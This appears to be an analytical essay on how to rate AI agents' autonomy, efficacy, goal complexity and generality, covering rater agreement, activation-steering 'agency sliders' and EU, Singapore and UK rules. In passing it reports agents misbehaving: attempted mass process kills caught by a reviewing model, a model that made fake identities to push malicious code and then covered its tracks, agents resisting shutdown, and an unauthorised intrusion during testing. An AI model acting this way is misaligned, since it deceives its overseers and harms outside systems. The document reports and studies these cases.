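| Auto mode in a sealed container without a network | A.4 | E.1 to E.2 | Its effects stay in a space that the user can reset. |
| Auto mode with administrator rights to a live system | A.4 | E.4 | It can stop or delete services that other people depend on. |

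The risk in the last row arose during a long session inside Anthropic, when the agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs). It also queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors that were training AI models. The reviewing model flagged the commands before they ran.

Permissions can also affect the ratings for goal complexity and generality. A user can block particular tools in any mode. If an agent can't run a project's tests, it has no good way to check one repair before starting the next, which could lower its goal complexity. Connecting the agent to a calendar and a mail account would strengthen the case for rating its generality G.3 rather than G.2.

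A rater also has to decide whether the second model counts as oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow for control by another AI system as well as by people. If the reviewing model acts for the principal, auto mode involves constant supervision and A.4 looks too high. If it is just part of the product, the agent works mostly unsupervised and A.4 looks right.

Manual mode's lower autonomy rating doesn't measure how well people supervise it. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary ones, and 13.6% refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so real users might be more careful, and Anthropic benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions. Still, the result is a reason to record who approves an agent's actions and how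 often they catch mistakes, along with the autonomy level.

Runs started by a script, with nobody at the keyboard, are harder to rate. They now begin in manual mode by default, and Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged another way to approve it. Such a run has no human supervision, as at A.5, but the agent can take only the few actions that never need permission.

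### Entry tests for 30 products

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, applied closely related criteria to many more products. They wanted to document how developers build, control and test important agents, so they first had to decide which products to include. Drawing on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel and on two other schemes, they set four tests of agency, and a product had to pass them all:

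| Criterion | Working rule |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | At least A.3 |
| Goal complexity | At least three tool calls without help, starting from a high-level request |
| Environmental interaction | Write access to a computer and the ability to choose tools |
| Generality | Ability to handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks |

The researchers began with 95 candidates, of which 30 passed these tests and further ones for importance and public availability, as of December 31, 2025. The Index excludes agents that work in only one field, such as law, but includes Claude Code because it can do general work through code.

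These rules are quick to check, but they don't correspond neatly to levels. An agent that finds a restaurant, reads its opening hours and books a table has made three tool calls, but it has only followed a simple sequence, which is GC.2 at most. Staufer and colleagues require the handling of vague instructions under generality, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include it in GC.5, the top level of goal complexity. A product could therefore pass the Index's test of generality with an ability that belongs on a different scale.

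The autonomy rule depends on a doubtful match between two scales. Staufer and colleagues equate A.3 with L2, the level on Feng and colleagues' scale at which the user is a collaborator. But an L2 user can take over the agent's work at any time, which resembles A.2. At A.3 the agent needs input only for critical decisions, which is closer to L3 or L4. Converting the Index's findings into A levels by this rule may therefore overstate how autonomous the products are.

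Staufer and colleagues recorded autonomy on Feng's scale, usually as a range:

| Product type | Products | Typical autonomy | How people are involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | L1 to L3 for the main chat assistants | The agent completes a set of actions and waits for the next message. |
| Browser agents | 5 | L4 to L5 | The user has little chance to steer a task once it has started. |
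| Business agents, during design | 13 | L1 to L2 | A person sets the triggers, actions and limits, sometimes with AI help. |
| The same business agents, after deployment | 13 | Often L3 to L5 | An event such as a new email starts the agent, and nobody need take part. |

The ranges can be wide even within one product. Ordinary chat is L1, while a "deep research" mode in the same application can be L3 to L5. The researchers rated Claude Code L1 to L4 before auto mode became its default. That range would still be correct, but many new users now start near the top of it instead of near the bottom.

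For platforms on which customers build their own agents, Staufer and colleagues rated the most capable version that a customer could readily set up. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, requires approval of actions by default, but they rated it L5 after deployment because a customer can have its agents start automatically and run in the background without approval. The rating reflects what the product allows, not how most customers use it.

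### Would independent raters agree?

The Index has 1,350 fields, 45 for each of its 30 products. Seven of the researchers filled them in from public sources, without running experiments. Each handled certain kinds of fields across all the products, and at least one colleague reviewed each entry. They found discrepancies in 37 fields, or 2.7%, and resolved them through discussion. They also used a language model to look for errors and gave the companies four weeks to send corrections, though only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments.

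This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it doesn't show that independent raters would agree on agentic profiles. The reviewers checked entries a colleague had already made, which is easier than choosing a level without seeing anyone else's answer. And most of the fields record facts, such as the price of a product or where its developer is incorporated.

Only one of the 45 fields gives an autonomy level, so the Index contains 30 autonomy ratings. The published total of 37 discrepancies doesn't rule out that reviewers disagreed about all 30, though that is very unlikely. Reviewers may also find it easier to accept a range such as L1 to L4, which covers four of the five levels, than a single level. The Index has no graded ratings for efficacy, goal complexity or generality, so it can't show whether raters would agree on those.

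Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, explains that a better test would need several raters to judge the same systems independently and a measure of agreement that allows for chance. If two raters each give A.3 to nine agents in ten and A.4 to the rest, choosing at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) without looking at the agents. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for this, with 1 again meaning perfect agreement. For ordered levels, Caban recommends versions that treat a disagreement between A.1 and A.5 as worse than one between A.3 and A.4.

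Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or risk, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a company may deploy a system or has complied with a rule. Few ratings of agents come with evidence that they meet any of these standards. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no statistic that corrects for chance. Caban selected the papers deliberately rather than at random, so the share among all such papers could differ.

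Raters can agree closely when the material is simple. For *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of how much autonomy software developers would accept from AI, two researchers separately sorted the answers of 67 participants into levels and reached a kappa of 0.94. Each answer stated what one person wanted, whereas someone rating Claude Code has to combine permissions, tools and surroundings that can change from one session to the next.

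Presgraves's ratings can't show whether raters agree, because one person made them all. That person also developed Airi, the companion program that scored highest of the six systems. Still, for every score, Presgraves recorded the evidence for that level and the reason for not awarding the next one, a practice worth copying. If agentic profiles came with such records, a second rater could see whether a disagreement came from different facts or from different readings of a definition. The AlphaGo dispute between E.1 and E.3 comes from different readings of a definition, so more research on AlphaGo would not settle it.

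### Model, product or deployment?

Raters sometimes disagree because they are rating different things. One may be rating a model, another the product that contains it, and a third a single deployment of that product, with particular settings and tools in a particular place. The four published profiles mix these categories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet "with tool use" is a model with unspecified tools, whereas the Waymo car is a complete product on public roads.

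Testers can measure some of what a model contributes to goal complexity and generality, but a model by itself has no fixed level of autonomy or efficacy, because both depend on its permissions and tools. Cihon and colleagues instead rated the scaffold, which is the code that runs around the model. Their ratings cover permissions set in that code but not where it is deployed, so the same code would get the same score on a student's laptop and on a hospital's server.

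A product's rating has to be a range, as the Index's entries show. Only a deployment can have a single profile, and even that may hide differences between tasks. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a language model of that name, contributors rated how autonomously AI had worked on different parts of their research and development. AI reached L4 on their five-level scale in running experiments and in deployment, but stayed around L2 in designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms. They concluded that it is better to describe autonomy for each task than to give the whole process one level.

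Anyone rating a deployment must also choose between rating what the agent usually does and what it could do. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that most agent actions in Anthropic's usage study were low-risk and reversible, and only a tiny fraction were irreversible, such as messages to outsiders. A rating based on typical behaviour would therefore be low. But efficacy concerns what an agent is able to change, so the rating should reflect an agent's permission to send those messages even if it rarely sends them.

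Kasirzadeh and Gabriel leave open when a changed agent becomes a different agent, and they favour regular reviews of each deployment. They expect new tools, memory or reasoning abilities to change an agent's profile even when the underlying model is the same. Feng and colleagues propose a more specific rule, under which an autonomy certificate would cover an agent with a stated model, prompts and tools in a stated environment, and a change to any of these could invalidate it. Adding a tool for altering a database, for instance, would require renewal, though a minor change could go through a faster check.

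Claude Code shows why neither a fixed timetable nor the version number is enough to decide when to review a system's profile. Version 2.1.205 was current in mid-July 2026, and by November the documentation referred to version 2.1.302. A full review of every release would have meant dozens of reviews in four months, most of them unnecessary. A yearly review could have missed the move from manual to auto mode, which raised the default autonomy from A.2 to A.4. Anthropic can also turn auto mode off temporarily from its own servers. New sessions then start in manual mode, so the profile changes without the user installing anything.

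It makes more sense to review a profile when a change could alter one of its ratings, such as a change in who approves actions, which systems the agent can reach, what it remembers or which model it runs on. For many business agents, though, no single organisation sees all of these changes. HubSpot can't foresee every way its customers will use Breeze, and the customers can't inspect its model. So HubSpot would have to report changes to the model and the available permissions, and each customer would have to record which permissions it had granted and what the agent could reach with them.

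## Are these the right four dimensions?

Keeping a profile up to date only helps if it records the right properties. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several other lists with different aims. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wanted to anticipate harms from systems that their developers do not fully control. Shavit and colleagues defined agentic systems for OpenAI and divided "agenticness" into four components. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, proposed five dimensions so that researchers could describe their systems in comparable terms. Lassiter and Bent later collected tests for these dimensions. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, looked for properties that a regulator could measure and limit inside a model. Presgraves wanted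 to measure how far a system directs itself.

Few of the dimensions match exactly, so the table gives the nearest equivalents:

| List | Near autonomy | Near efficacy | Near goal complexity | Near generality | No near equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Directness of impact | Directness of impact | Long-term planning | None | Underspecification, goal-directedness |
| Shavit and colleagues | Independent execution | None | Goal complexity | Parts of goal complexity and environmental complexity | Adaptability, rest of environmental complexity |
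| Bent | Autonomy | Environmental interaction | Goal-directed behaviour | None | Learning and adaptation, temporal coherence |
| Boddy and Joseph | Independent operation | None | None | None | Preference rigidity, goal persistence |
| Presgraves | Cognitive autonomy | Environmental agency | Goal formation | None | Temporal persistence, social agency, creative agency, self-awareness |

Every list has something close to autonomy. Generality has the least support, although some of the disagreement is only about how to classify it. Shavit and colleagues say agenticness is distinct from generality, but their "goal complexity" includes how wide a range of goals a system can achieve. They illustrate environmental complexity by comparing a system that plays any board game expertly with one that plays only chess, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use board games to illustrate the second level of generality.

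### Instructions, surprises and difficult surroundings

Chan and colleagues define underspecification as the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without being told concretely how. They compare two ways of compiling a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the document. With a more agentic system, the person only has to provide the topic and doesn't specify which papers are relevant.

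The four ratings don't fully capture how much direction an agent receives. Suppose two agents work all night unsupervised, one from its owner's forty-step checklist and the other from a single sentence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as freedom from direction as well as oversight, but most of their levels only describe which tasks the agent does and how closely it is overseen. Both agents could get the same autonomy level, though the owner knows much less about what the second will do.

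Directness of impact is the degree to which a system affects the world without a human in between. Chan and colleagues say it is the characteristic closest to autonomy, a word they avoid because it combines things they want to keep separate. Many factory robots are highly autonomous in that they run for long periods without an operator. But they stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making, so Chan and colleagues do not credit them with agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel can describe the same robot without deciding whether it has agency, by rating it high on autonomy and low on goal complexity and generality.

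Chan and colleagues also rate goal-directedness, the degree to which a system acts as if designed or trained to achieve a particular measurable objective. A recommendation system may pursue clicks very consistently, and they note that a predictive algorithm can learn to change what users like instead of getting better at predicting it. Because getting clicks is a simple goal, a low goal complexity rating could make the recommendation system look harmless. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a predecessor of the 30-product index, traces the risks specific to agents to these four characteristics. It contrasts chatbots, which often cause harm through people who act on their output, with agents that can attack a website themselves.

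Shavit and colleagues add environmental complexity and adaptability, which concern the conditions an agent works in. Environmental complexity covers how many fields, interested parties and outside tools are involved, and how long the work lasts, whereas efficacy concerns how much the environment matters to people. A delivery robot in an empty warehouse and one on a crowded pavement both work in a physical environment, but the second has to deal with dogs, children and roadworks. Adaptability is how well a system copes with such surprises. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a rule-based customer service program, which is less adaptable than a human representative because it can't handle a request that nobody foresaw.

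In *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) review the literature to find which of Shavit's four components affect an agent's reliability once it is in use. They conclude that environmental complexity and adaptability matter most, because testing before release covers only some of the situations an agent will meet. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not rate either component directly.

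This conclusion partly follows from how Flehmig and colleagues set up the question. They assume the agent passed perfect tests before release, which already removes most failures caused by a goal that is too complex for it. They also measure reliability by the share of tasks an agent completes, so an agent that completes its task in a way nobody wanted still counts as reliable. But they make a good case for using the two missing properties to predict failures in unfamiliar conditions.

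### Measuring agency inside the model

Boddy and Joseph argue that tests of AI agents confuse agency with intelligence. If an agent fails to book a flight, it may have been unable to use the website, or it may have stopped at the first difficulty to ask what to do. A completion rate records both as failures. They want a measure of agency that leaves ability out, and from work in biology, philosophy, psychology, law and computer science they choose three dimensions as a starting point:

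- **Preference rigidity** is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding from task to task, whatever the task at hand requires.
- **Independent operation** is how far it proceeds without continuous oversight, making reasonable assumptions instead of repeatedly asking for clarification.
- **Goal persistence** is how far it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, changing its strategy when the first attempt fails.

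Boddy and Joseph propose to measure these dimensions from the model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect some property from those numbers. In 2024, Chen and colleagues used probes to read a chatbot's internal representation of its user, including age, gender and education, and built a dashboard on which users could change it. Boddy and Joseph would train similar probes on multi-step scenarios and give each dimension an "agency slider" that runs from −1 to 1.

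Each slider would need two probes. A reader probe scores how strongly the dimension is present, and a control probe supplies the direction in which to push the activations. At selected layers, the system would then make this change:

h ← h + α × v

Here h is the list of activations, v is the direction for the dimension, and α is the size of the push. An automatic controller adjusts α until the reader's score reaches the slider's setting. Suppose the reader scores a travel agent's persistence at 0.6 and its owner sets the slider to −0.5. The controller pushes against the persistence direction until the score falls to −0.5. If the method works, an agent that finds a flight sold out should report back sooner instead of trying one airline after another. To make settings comparable between models, a push of size 1 would move the reader's underlying score by one standard deviation on a fixed set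 of tests.

Boddy and Joseph suggest different settings for different jobs. A research assistant could operate independently but have low preference rigidity, so that it stays responsive to its user. An agent in critical infrastructure could have low rigidity and low independence but high persistence, to make it reliable.

They describe four ways to use the measurements. Regulators could require tests before release to check that an agent stays within its designated level under adversarial conditions, much like crash tests for cars. They could also cap agents at lower levels in sensitive fields, even when the systems are very capable. Insurers could charge more for agents with high agency. Governments could set a ceiling that no developer may exceed, to prevent society-wide harm.

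Boddy and Joseph hypothesise that probes can measure and control agency, but they say the approach still needs empirical validation. A method that works for a fairly stable fact, such as a user's age, may not work for persistence, which shows only over many steps. The reader's score is also a poor check on success, because the controller adjusts the model until that score looks right. Testers would have to check the behaviour separately, for example by counting how many alternatives the agent tries after a refusal.

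Boddy and Joseph expect reading a model's activations to be harder to fool than checking the agent's output, which a deceptive agent could manipulate. But it requires access to the model's internals, which the developers of closed models would have to grant.

The three dimensions are also less independent of intelligence than Boddy and Joseph intend. By their definition, a persistent agent tries another strategy when its first one fails. An agent that can think of only one way to book a flight has no other strategy to try, however strongly its training favours carrying on. Persistence may also need different settings for different kinds of obstacle. An agent that runs a water plant should keep working when a sensor fails but stop when an engineer tells it to. Boddy and Joseph cite agents that resisted shutdown as a reason for their proposal, so a single high setting for persistence could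 encourage some of the behaviour they want to prevent.

Boddy and Joseph's list also has no equivalent of efficacy. A model would have the same three scores whether it had access to a calculator or to a company's bank account, so an insurer who knew only the slider settings couldn't tell how large a claim might be. They would address this with the separate limits for each field of use.

### Acting unprompted

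The Autonomous Agency Scale, which Presgraves published in July 2026, measures what a system does when nobody has given it a task. Presgraves treats this as separate from how long a task the system can complete, since an agent could finish a week's work on request and then do nothing until the next request.

The top levels for idle behaviour depend on what Presgraves calls the Idle-Gap Test. A tester removes every prompt, schedule and outside event, then watches whether the system still does anything that comes from its own internal state. Manus and Hermes, two of the agents Presgraves rated, each averaged 2.43 out of 5 while working for a user. When idle, Hermes averaged higher than Manus (1.86 compared with 0.71) because it runs a nightly self-improvement cycle. Neither passed the test, because everything they did while idle was scheduled.

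Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale doesn't measure who starts the work, so it could miss this difference. Raters could also disagree about how to apply the test. The only system to pass was Airi, the companion program that Presgraves developed, and it uses a timer. Presgraves argues that a timer that only wakes a program is not a schedule if nobody could predict from the timer what the program will do next. A rater who rejected that argument would lower the affected scores from 4 to 2.

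*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) classifies agency by type rather than by degree. Agency can be moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. A corporation is a conventional example of collective, legal, non-human agency. An AI system that could create legal rights and duties through its own actions would be an individual, legal, non-human agent, and would not also have to be a moral agent. Fourie considers this possibility controversial but does not rule it out.

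Fourie points out that agentic profiles do not show which type of agency a system has. A trading program could have the same four ratings in two countries even if one treated the program's contracts as the program's own and the other treated them as its owner's. The typology therefore describes a different property from the other lists, and it could complement any of them.

### Do goal complexity and generality measure agency at all?

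By Boddy and Joseph's standard, two of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions, goal complexity and generality, measure the wrong thing, because they describe what an agent is able to do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel even call goal complexity "a critical dimension of overall agent capability". A chatbot that answers questions on every subject is very general but does nothing until someone asks, while a computer worm that can do only one thing keeps copying itself from machine to machine without anyone's help.

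This is a fair objection to calling all four ratings dimensions of agency, but a weaker one to including them in a profile, because the harm an agent can do depends on its abilities as well as its independence. Suppose two agents have the same permissions and the same access to a company's accounts. One loses track after three steps, while the other can set up a supplier, agree on a contract and arrange monthly payments. The second agent could do the company more harm if its goal were mistaken. A regulator that took ability out of the profile would have to record it somewhere else.

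The objection does give a reason not to infer one kind of property from the other. Feng and colleagues want developers to match an agent's autonomy to its intended use. They also argue that capability tests are not enough to measure autonomy, and Lassiter and Bent agree. A high generality rating shows that an agent could work in many fields, but not that anyone lets it work unsupervised in any of them. Profiles would be clearer if they labelled goal complexity and generality as capabilities.

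### Persistence, memory and learning

Fourie describes an incident that shows what the four ratings can miss. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing the cybersecurity skills of Mythos 5, then an unreleased Anthropic model. To achieve its assigned goal, the model researched the maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to persuade a maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

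A profile could record that the model was unsupervised, could reach outsiders and could carry out an elaborate plan. Another agent with the same four ratings might have stopped and reported the problem when the maintainer objected. Boddy and Joseph's goal persistence is meant to capture that difference. But the fake identities and the cover-up also involve deception, and none of the lists has a separate rating for that.

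Bent's list adds learning and memory, which Bent calls temporal coherence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat memory as something that raises goal complexity, so on their view a profile already reflects memory through its effects.

Memory can be useful without making an agent's goals more complex, as Bent's example of a robot vacuum cleaner shows. Bent gives the robot the middle of three levels for temporal coherence because it stores maps, its cleaning history and the position of its charger. It gets the lowest level for goal-directed behaviour because its only goal is to clean. Memory can also create its own risks. For example, an agent that remembers what a customer said last month could repeat it to someone else.

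Learning causes a different problem, because it can make an agent's profile out of date even when nobody changes the agent's permissions, tools or model. Bent distinguishes autonomy, which helps an agent cope with a fault now, from learning, which helps it do better the next time. Lassiter and Bent discuss generality under learning, but an agent can have either without the other. An assistant with fixed skills in ten fields is general but doesn't learn, while a quality-inspection agent that gets better at spotting one kind of defect learns without becoming general.

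Some tests for these properties already exist. Lassiter and Bent describe a test of learning, which subtracts an agent's performance without examples from its performance after a few. If an agent fills in 40% of unfamiliar forms correctly at first and 70% after seeing five completed ones, it gains 30 percentage points. For memory, testers can calculate how often an agent correctly uses earlier information that a later step requires. One proposed pass mark is 95% for tasks of two or three steps, and 70% for tasks of eight or more. Lassiter and Bent still recommend new benchmarks for memory systems and for awareness of the current state of a task.

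They also criticise Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for never defining the "mastery" that their generality levels require, and suggest borrowing a definition from behavioural research, based on how accurate a learner is and how often it reaches that accuracy. New dimensions would need similar definitions, and each one would give raters another level to disagree about. An easier solution is to keep the four ratings and add a few plain facts: whether the agent keeps information between sessions, whether experience changes its behaviour, and what it does when a person refuses a request.

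### Would fewer dimensions do?

The opposite complaint is that four dimensions are too many. If agents that rate high on one nearly always rate high on the others, a single number would be simpler and lose little information. Bent's claim that the five dimensions affect one another gives this some support. For example, better memory helps an agent model its environment, and skill in handling the environment makes more autonomy possible.

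Statistics from AI benchmarks seem to support it too. Researchers often use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), one such combination accounts for 79.4% of the variation among leading models. This is as much variation as about nine and a half separate benchmarks carry, whereas the largest combination in random data would rarely carry as much as two. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied a related method to 156 language models and ten benchmarks, and found that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for a set of five benchmarks, compared with the 40–60% that psychologists usually attribute to general intelligence in people.

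The single factor does not fully explain even capabilities. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes an analysis by Krakauer of 39 models and 14 benchmarks, in which the main component's share fell from as much as 92% to about 64% as models specialising in reasoning appeared. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that one number per model predicts benchmark scores well, but it also cites an analysis of much the same data that found a second component. This component, called "Claudiness", combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics and is common in Claude models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* itself reports almost no correlation (0.04) between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge, although that figure may rest on as few as five models.

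These studies are also more likely to find a single factor because they compare language models, nearly all of which were built for general use. Including a Go program or a railway scheduler, which would do very well at one task and fail at almost everything else, would weaken the correlations. The results suggest that one number may often be enough to compare the capabilities of general-purpose models, but they don't show that goal complexity and generality go together in every kind of agent.

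Benchmark scores are even less informative about autonomy and efficacy, because a score measures a model in a particular test setup, whereas these two ratings depend heavily on permissions and tools that deployers choose. Switching Claude Code from manual to automatic approval can raise its autonomy from A.2 to A.4, and putting it in a sealed container can lower its efficacy from E.3 to E.1. Neither change affects the model's ability at mathematics. If a firm deployed a weak model and a strong one with every combination of these settings, capability would not correlate with permissions.

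Deployers do not choose settings at random and may give better models more freedom, so the ratings could still rise together across the market. In the four profiles that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel published, the correlation is 0.94 between efficacy and goal complexity and −0.43 between autonomy and generality, if the levels are treated as ordinary numbers. But the researchers picked these four systems to illustrate differences, and four are far too few to show how agents in general behave.

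Even with a strong correlation of 0.8, two ratings that both followed a bell curve would rank about one in five pairs of agents in opposite orders. Some of these disagreements would involve the agents a safety tester most needs to find, such as an unreliable model with permission to move money. A single score would place that model in the middle, next to a more reliable model that needs approval for every payment.

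### Evidence that could choose between the lists

Researchers could start by measuring how often raters agree when the same people independently rate the same deployments using each list. Simply counting matching answers would unfairly favour Bent's three levels over a scale with six, because two people choosing levels at random would agree a third of the time with three levels and a sixth of the time with six. The comparison would therefore need a statistic that corrects for chance.

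Testers could check whether the ratings are independent by changing one thing at a time. Turning off approvals should raise autonomy without changing generality, and replacing the model with a better one under the same permissions should not change autonomy. If a rating changes when it shouldn't, its definition probably overlaps with another. Independence alone doesn't justify a dimension, which must also measure something regulators need to know.

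The most useful evidence would show whether agents' ratings predict incidents. Raters would have to score each agent before any incident, since knowing that an agent had emptied an account may lead them to rate it as more powerful. Researchers could then test which list of dimensions best predicts incidents in deployments they hadn't used to fit their predictions. They should also check whether each list predicts incidents better than a few simple facts do, such as how many hours the agent runs and whether it can spend money.

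Such a study would have to be large. If 2% of deployments had a serious incident each year, 200 deployments would produce about four incidents a year, too few to compare lists of three to seven dimensions. Researchers would need about 2,500 deployments to expect 50 incidents a year. They would also have to record safeguards separately, because a hospital that watches its most powerful agents closely may have few accidents with them, which would make high efficacy look safe.

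The published frameworks are still far from having this kind of evidence. Bent describes the worked ratings as purely illustrative, Presgraves says that agreement between raters is unknown, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call for further work on consistent measurement. Different lists of dimensions might also predict different things. Adaptability could better predict how often agents fail in unfamiliar conditions, and efficacy how much damage each failure does. There would be a good reason to add persistence to the four ratings if it improved predictions for new deployments. A safety regulator could drop generality if leaving it out made no difference to predictions of any kind of harm.

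## What does a shared vocabulary do for law and regulation?

Lawmakers are writing rules about AI agents without knowing which dimensions best predict harm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe two approaches lawmakers already use. Risk-proportionate rules, such as the EU's AI Act, require stronger safeguards for systems that could do more harm. Sector rules address problems in one field, such as road safety for driverless cars or the protection of children who use classroom assistants. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think both approaches would work better if regulators could identify which properties of an agent create a risk. They link each of their four ratings to a different decision.

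### Four ratings and four decisions

Autonomy determines how strong oversight should be, from periodic review at A.1 to continuous monitoring at A.4. Efficacy determines which safeguards an agent needs. An agent inside a sealed simulation may need only basic controls, whereas one that runs a power station needs comprehensive safety measures and an impact assessment.

Goal complexity determines how hard it is to verify that an agent does what people want. If an agent only summarises documents, testers can compare its summaries with human-written ones. But people may not be able to directly judge the results of an agent that makes long-term plans and trades one value off against another. To help with this, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest breaking the evaluation into levels that people can manage and examining the model's internal workings.

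Generality determines whether rules for one sector are enough. A specialised agent can do serious harm in its own field but is unlikely to affect other fields. A general agent can carry a fault from one sector to another or end up in uses that nobody tested, which is a reason for rules that apply across sectors.

### An insurance agent gains the power to pay

Suppose an insurer uses an agent for household claims, such as damage from burst pipes. The agent reads the policy, the photographs and the repair quotes, asks the customer for anything missing and recommends an amount. A claims handler makes every decision. A year later, the insurer lets the agent pay claims of up to $2,000 by itself.

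| Dimension | Before | After | What the new rating calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3: a handler decides each claim | A.4: the agent settles small claims alone | Continuous monitoring and a way to stop payments |
| Efficacy | E.2: the agent only advises | E.3 if a bank transfer counts as direct action, otherwise still E.2 | Payment limits and a delay before money leaves |
| Goal complexity | GC.3: it checks cover, damage and cost | GC.3 | No change |
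| Generality | G.2: it handles related types of claim | G.2 | No change |

The first two rows are useful. If the agent handles 400 small claims a day, a fault could cost the insurer $800,000 by the next morning. A daily limit of $100,000 would cut that possible loss by seven-eighths, and delaying payments by a day would give staff time to cancel them.

The other two rows are misleading because verification does become harder. When handlers decided every claim, the insurer could compare each of the agent's recommendations with a human decision. Once the agent pays claims by itself, the insurer has to arrange checks. If 1% of payments are wrong, a random sample of 50 has only about a 40% chance of including a wrong one, and raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of about 300. The difficulty of verification therefore depends on autonomy as well as goal complexity.

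The agent's range of skills has not changed either, but the insurer may now have to consider payment and financial crime rules as well as insurance rules. Which sector's rules apply depends on the agent's permissions as well as its generality. The four ratings work well as a checklist, but regulators should not expect each rating to be enough to settle one decision.

### Which dimensions do present rules use?

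The EU's AI Act, which the European Commission calls the first-ever legal framework on AI, defines an AI system as one that, among other things, is designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and produces outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The Act does not define these levels. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the autonomy condition excludes only systems designed to work solely with full manual human involvement. It therefore covers nearly everything above A.0 but does not distinguish one agent from another.

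Other parts of the Act make finer distinctions. People must oversee a high-risk system in a way that suits its risks, autonomy and context of use. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on a list of uses, which includes pricing life and health insurance but not settling household claims. The insurance agent's use would not be on the list before or after it gained the power to pay claims.

For general-purpose models, the EU AI Act's criteria for systemic risk include the number of tasks a model can do, its level of autonomy, the tools it has access to and how many people use it. These are close to generality, autonomy and efficacy, but the criteria have no clear equivalent of goal complexity.

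The Act's definition covers agents without naming them, so *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) goes too far when it argues that the Act's scope fails to consider agentic AI because lawmakers wrote it before agents became common. It is less clear what regulators can do about agents. Enforcement started on August 2, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the EU considers its existing powers sufficient, while legal experts question how far they extend. In one of the incidents behind that dispute, a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

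Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to consider an agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task, its access to data and outside systems, and whether people can reverse its actions. It then advises them to limit what the agent may do. These factors cover three of the four dimensions and add reversibility, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel only suggest as an extension.

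In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for evidence on securing agents that plan and act autonomously. It then began a standards initiative on agents' security, identity and ability to work together. This work covers how to recognise agents and control their access, but it does not grade them. The Federal Reserve's guidance to banks on the risks of financial models excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Liu and colleagues.

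| Text | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: definition of an AI system | Yes, without levels | Influence on environments | Mentions objectives but not their complexity | No |
| AI Act: systemic risk of models | Yes | Tools and number of users | No | Number of tasks |
| Singapore's framework | Yes | Access, scope and reversibility of actions | Complexity of the task | No |
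| NIST's work on agents | Yes, without levels | Effects on real systems | Mentions planning | No |

All four texts refer to autonomy and to something like efficacy, but none defines steps that a court or a company could use to compare two agents.

### How the driving levels became a legal line

The SAE driving scale has six levels, but laws that use it tend to sort them into just two groups. California, for example, applies its permit rules for autonomous vehicles to Levels 3 to 5, so a car at Level 2 needs no such permit.

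In Britain, whether a car is driving itself determines who is responsible. Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025) associate two Acts with Level 3 and above in *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, a policy brief from the think tank interface and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Under the 2018 Act, if a car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Under the 2024 Act, the company authorised to put the system on the road is responsible for offences such as speeding while the car is driving itself. The person in the driver's seat must still make sure that passengers wear seatbelts.

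Under the 2024 Act, the test is whether the car can drive itself safely and legally while nobody is monitoring it or the road in order to intervene. The Act contains no numbered levels, and judges can apply its test without deciding whether a car is at Level 3 or Level 4.

The levels have caused confusion partly because they depend on the role a car's design gives the driver, which outsiders can easily misjudge. Tesla sold a Level 2 system, which needs constant supervision, under the name "Full Self-Driving". A buyer who relied on the name would have expected much more autonomy than a Level 2 system has.

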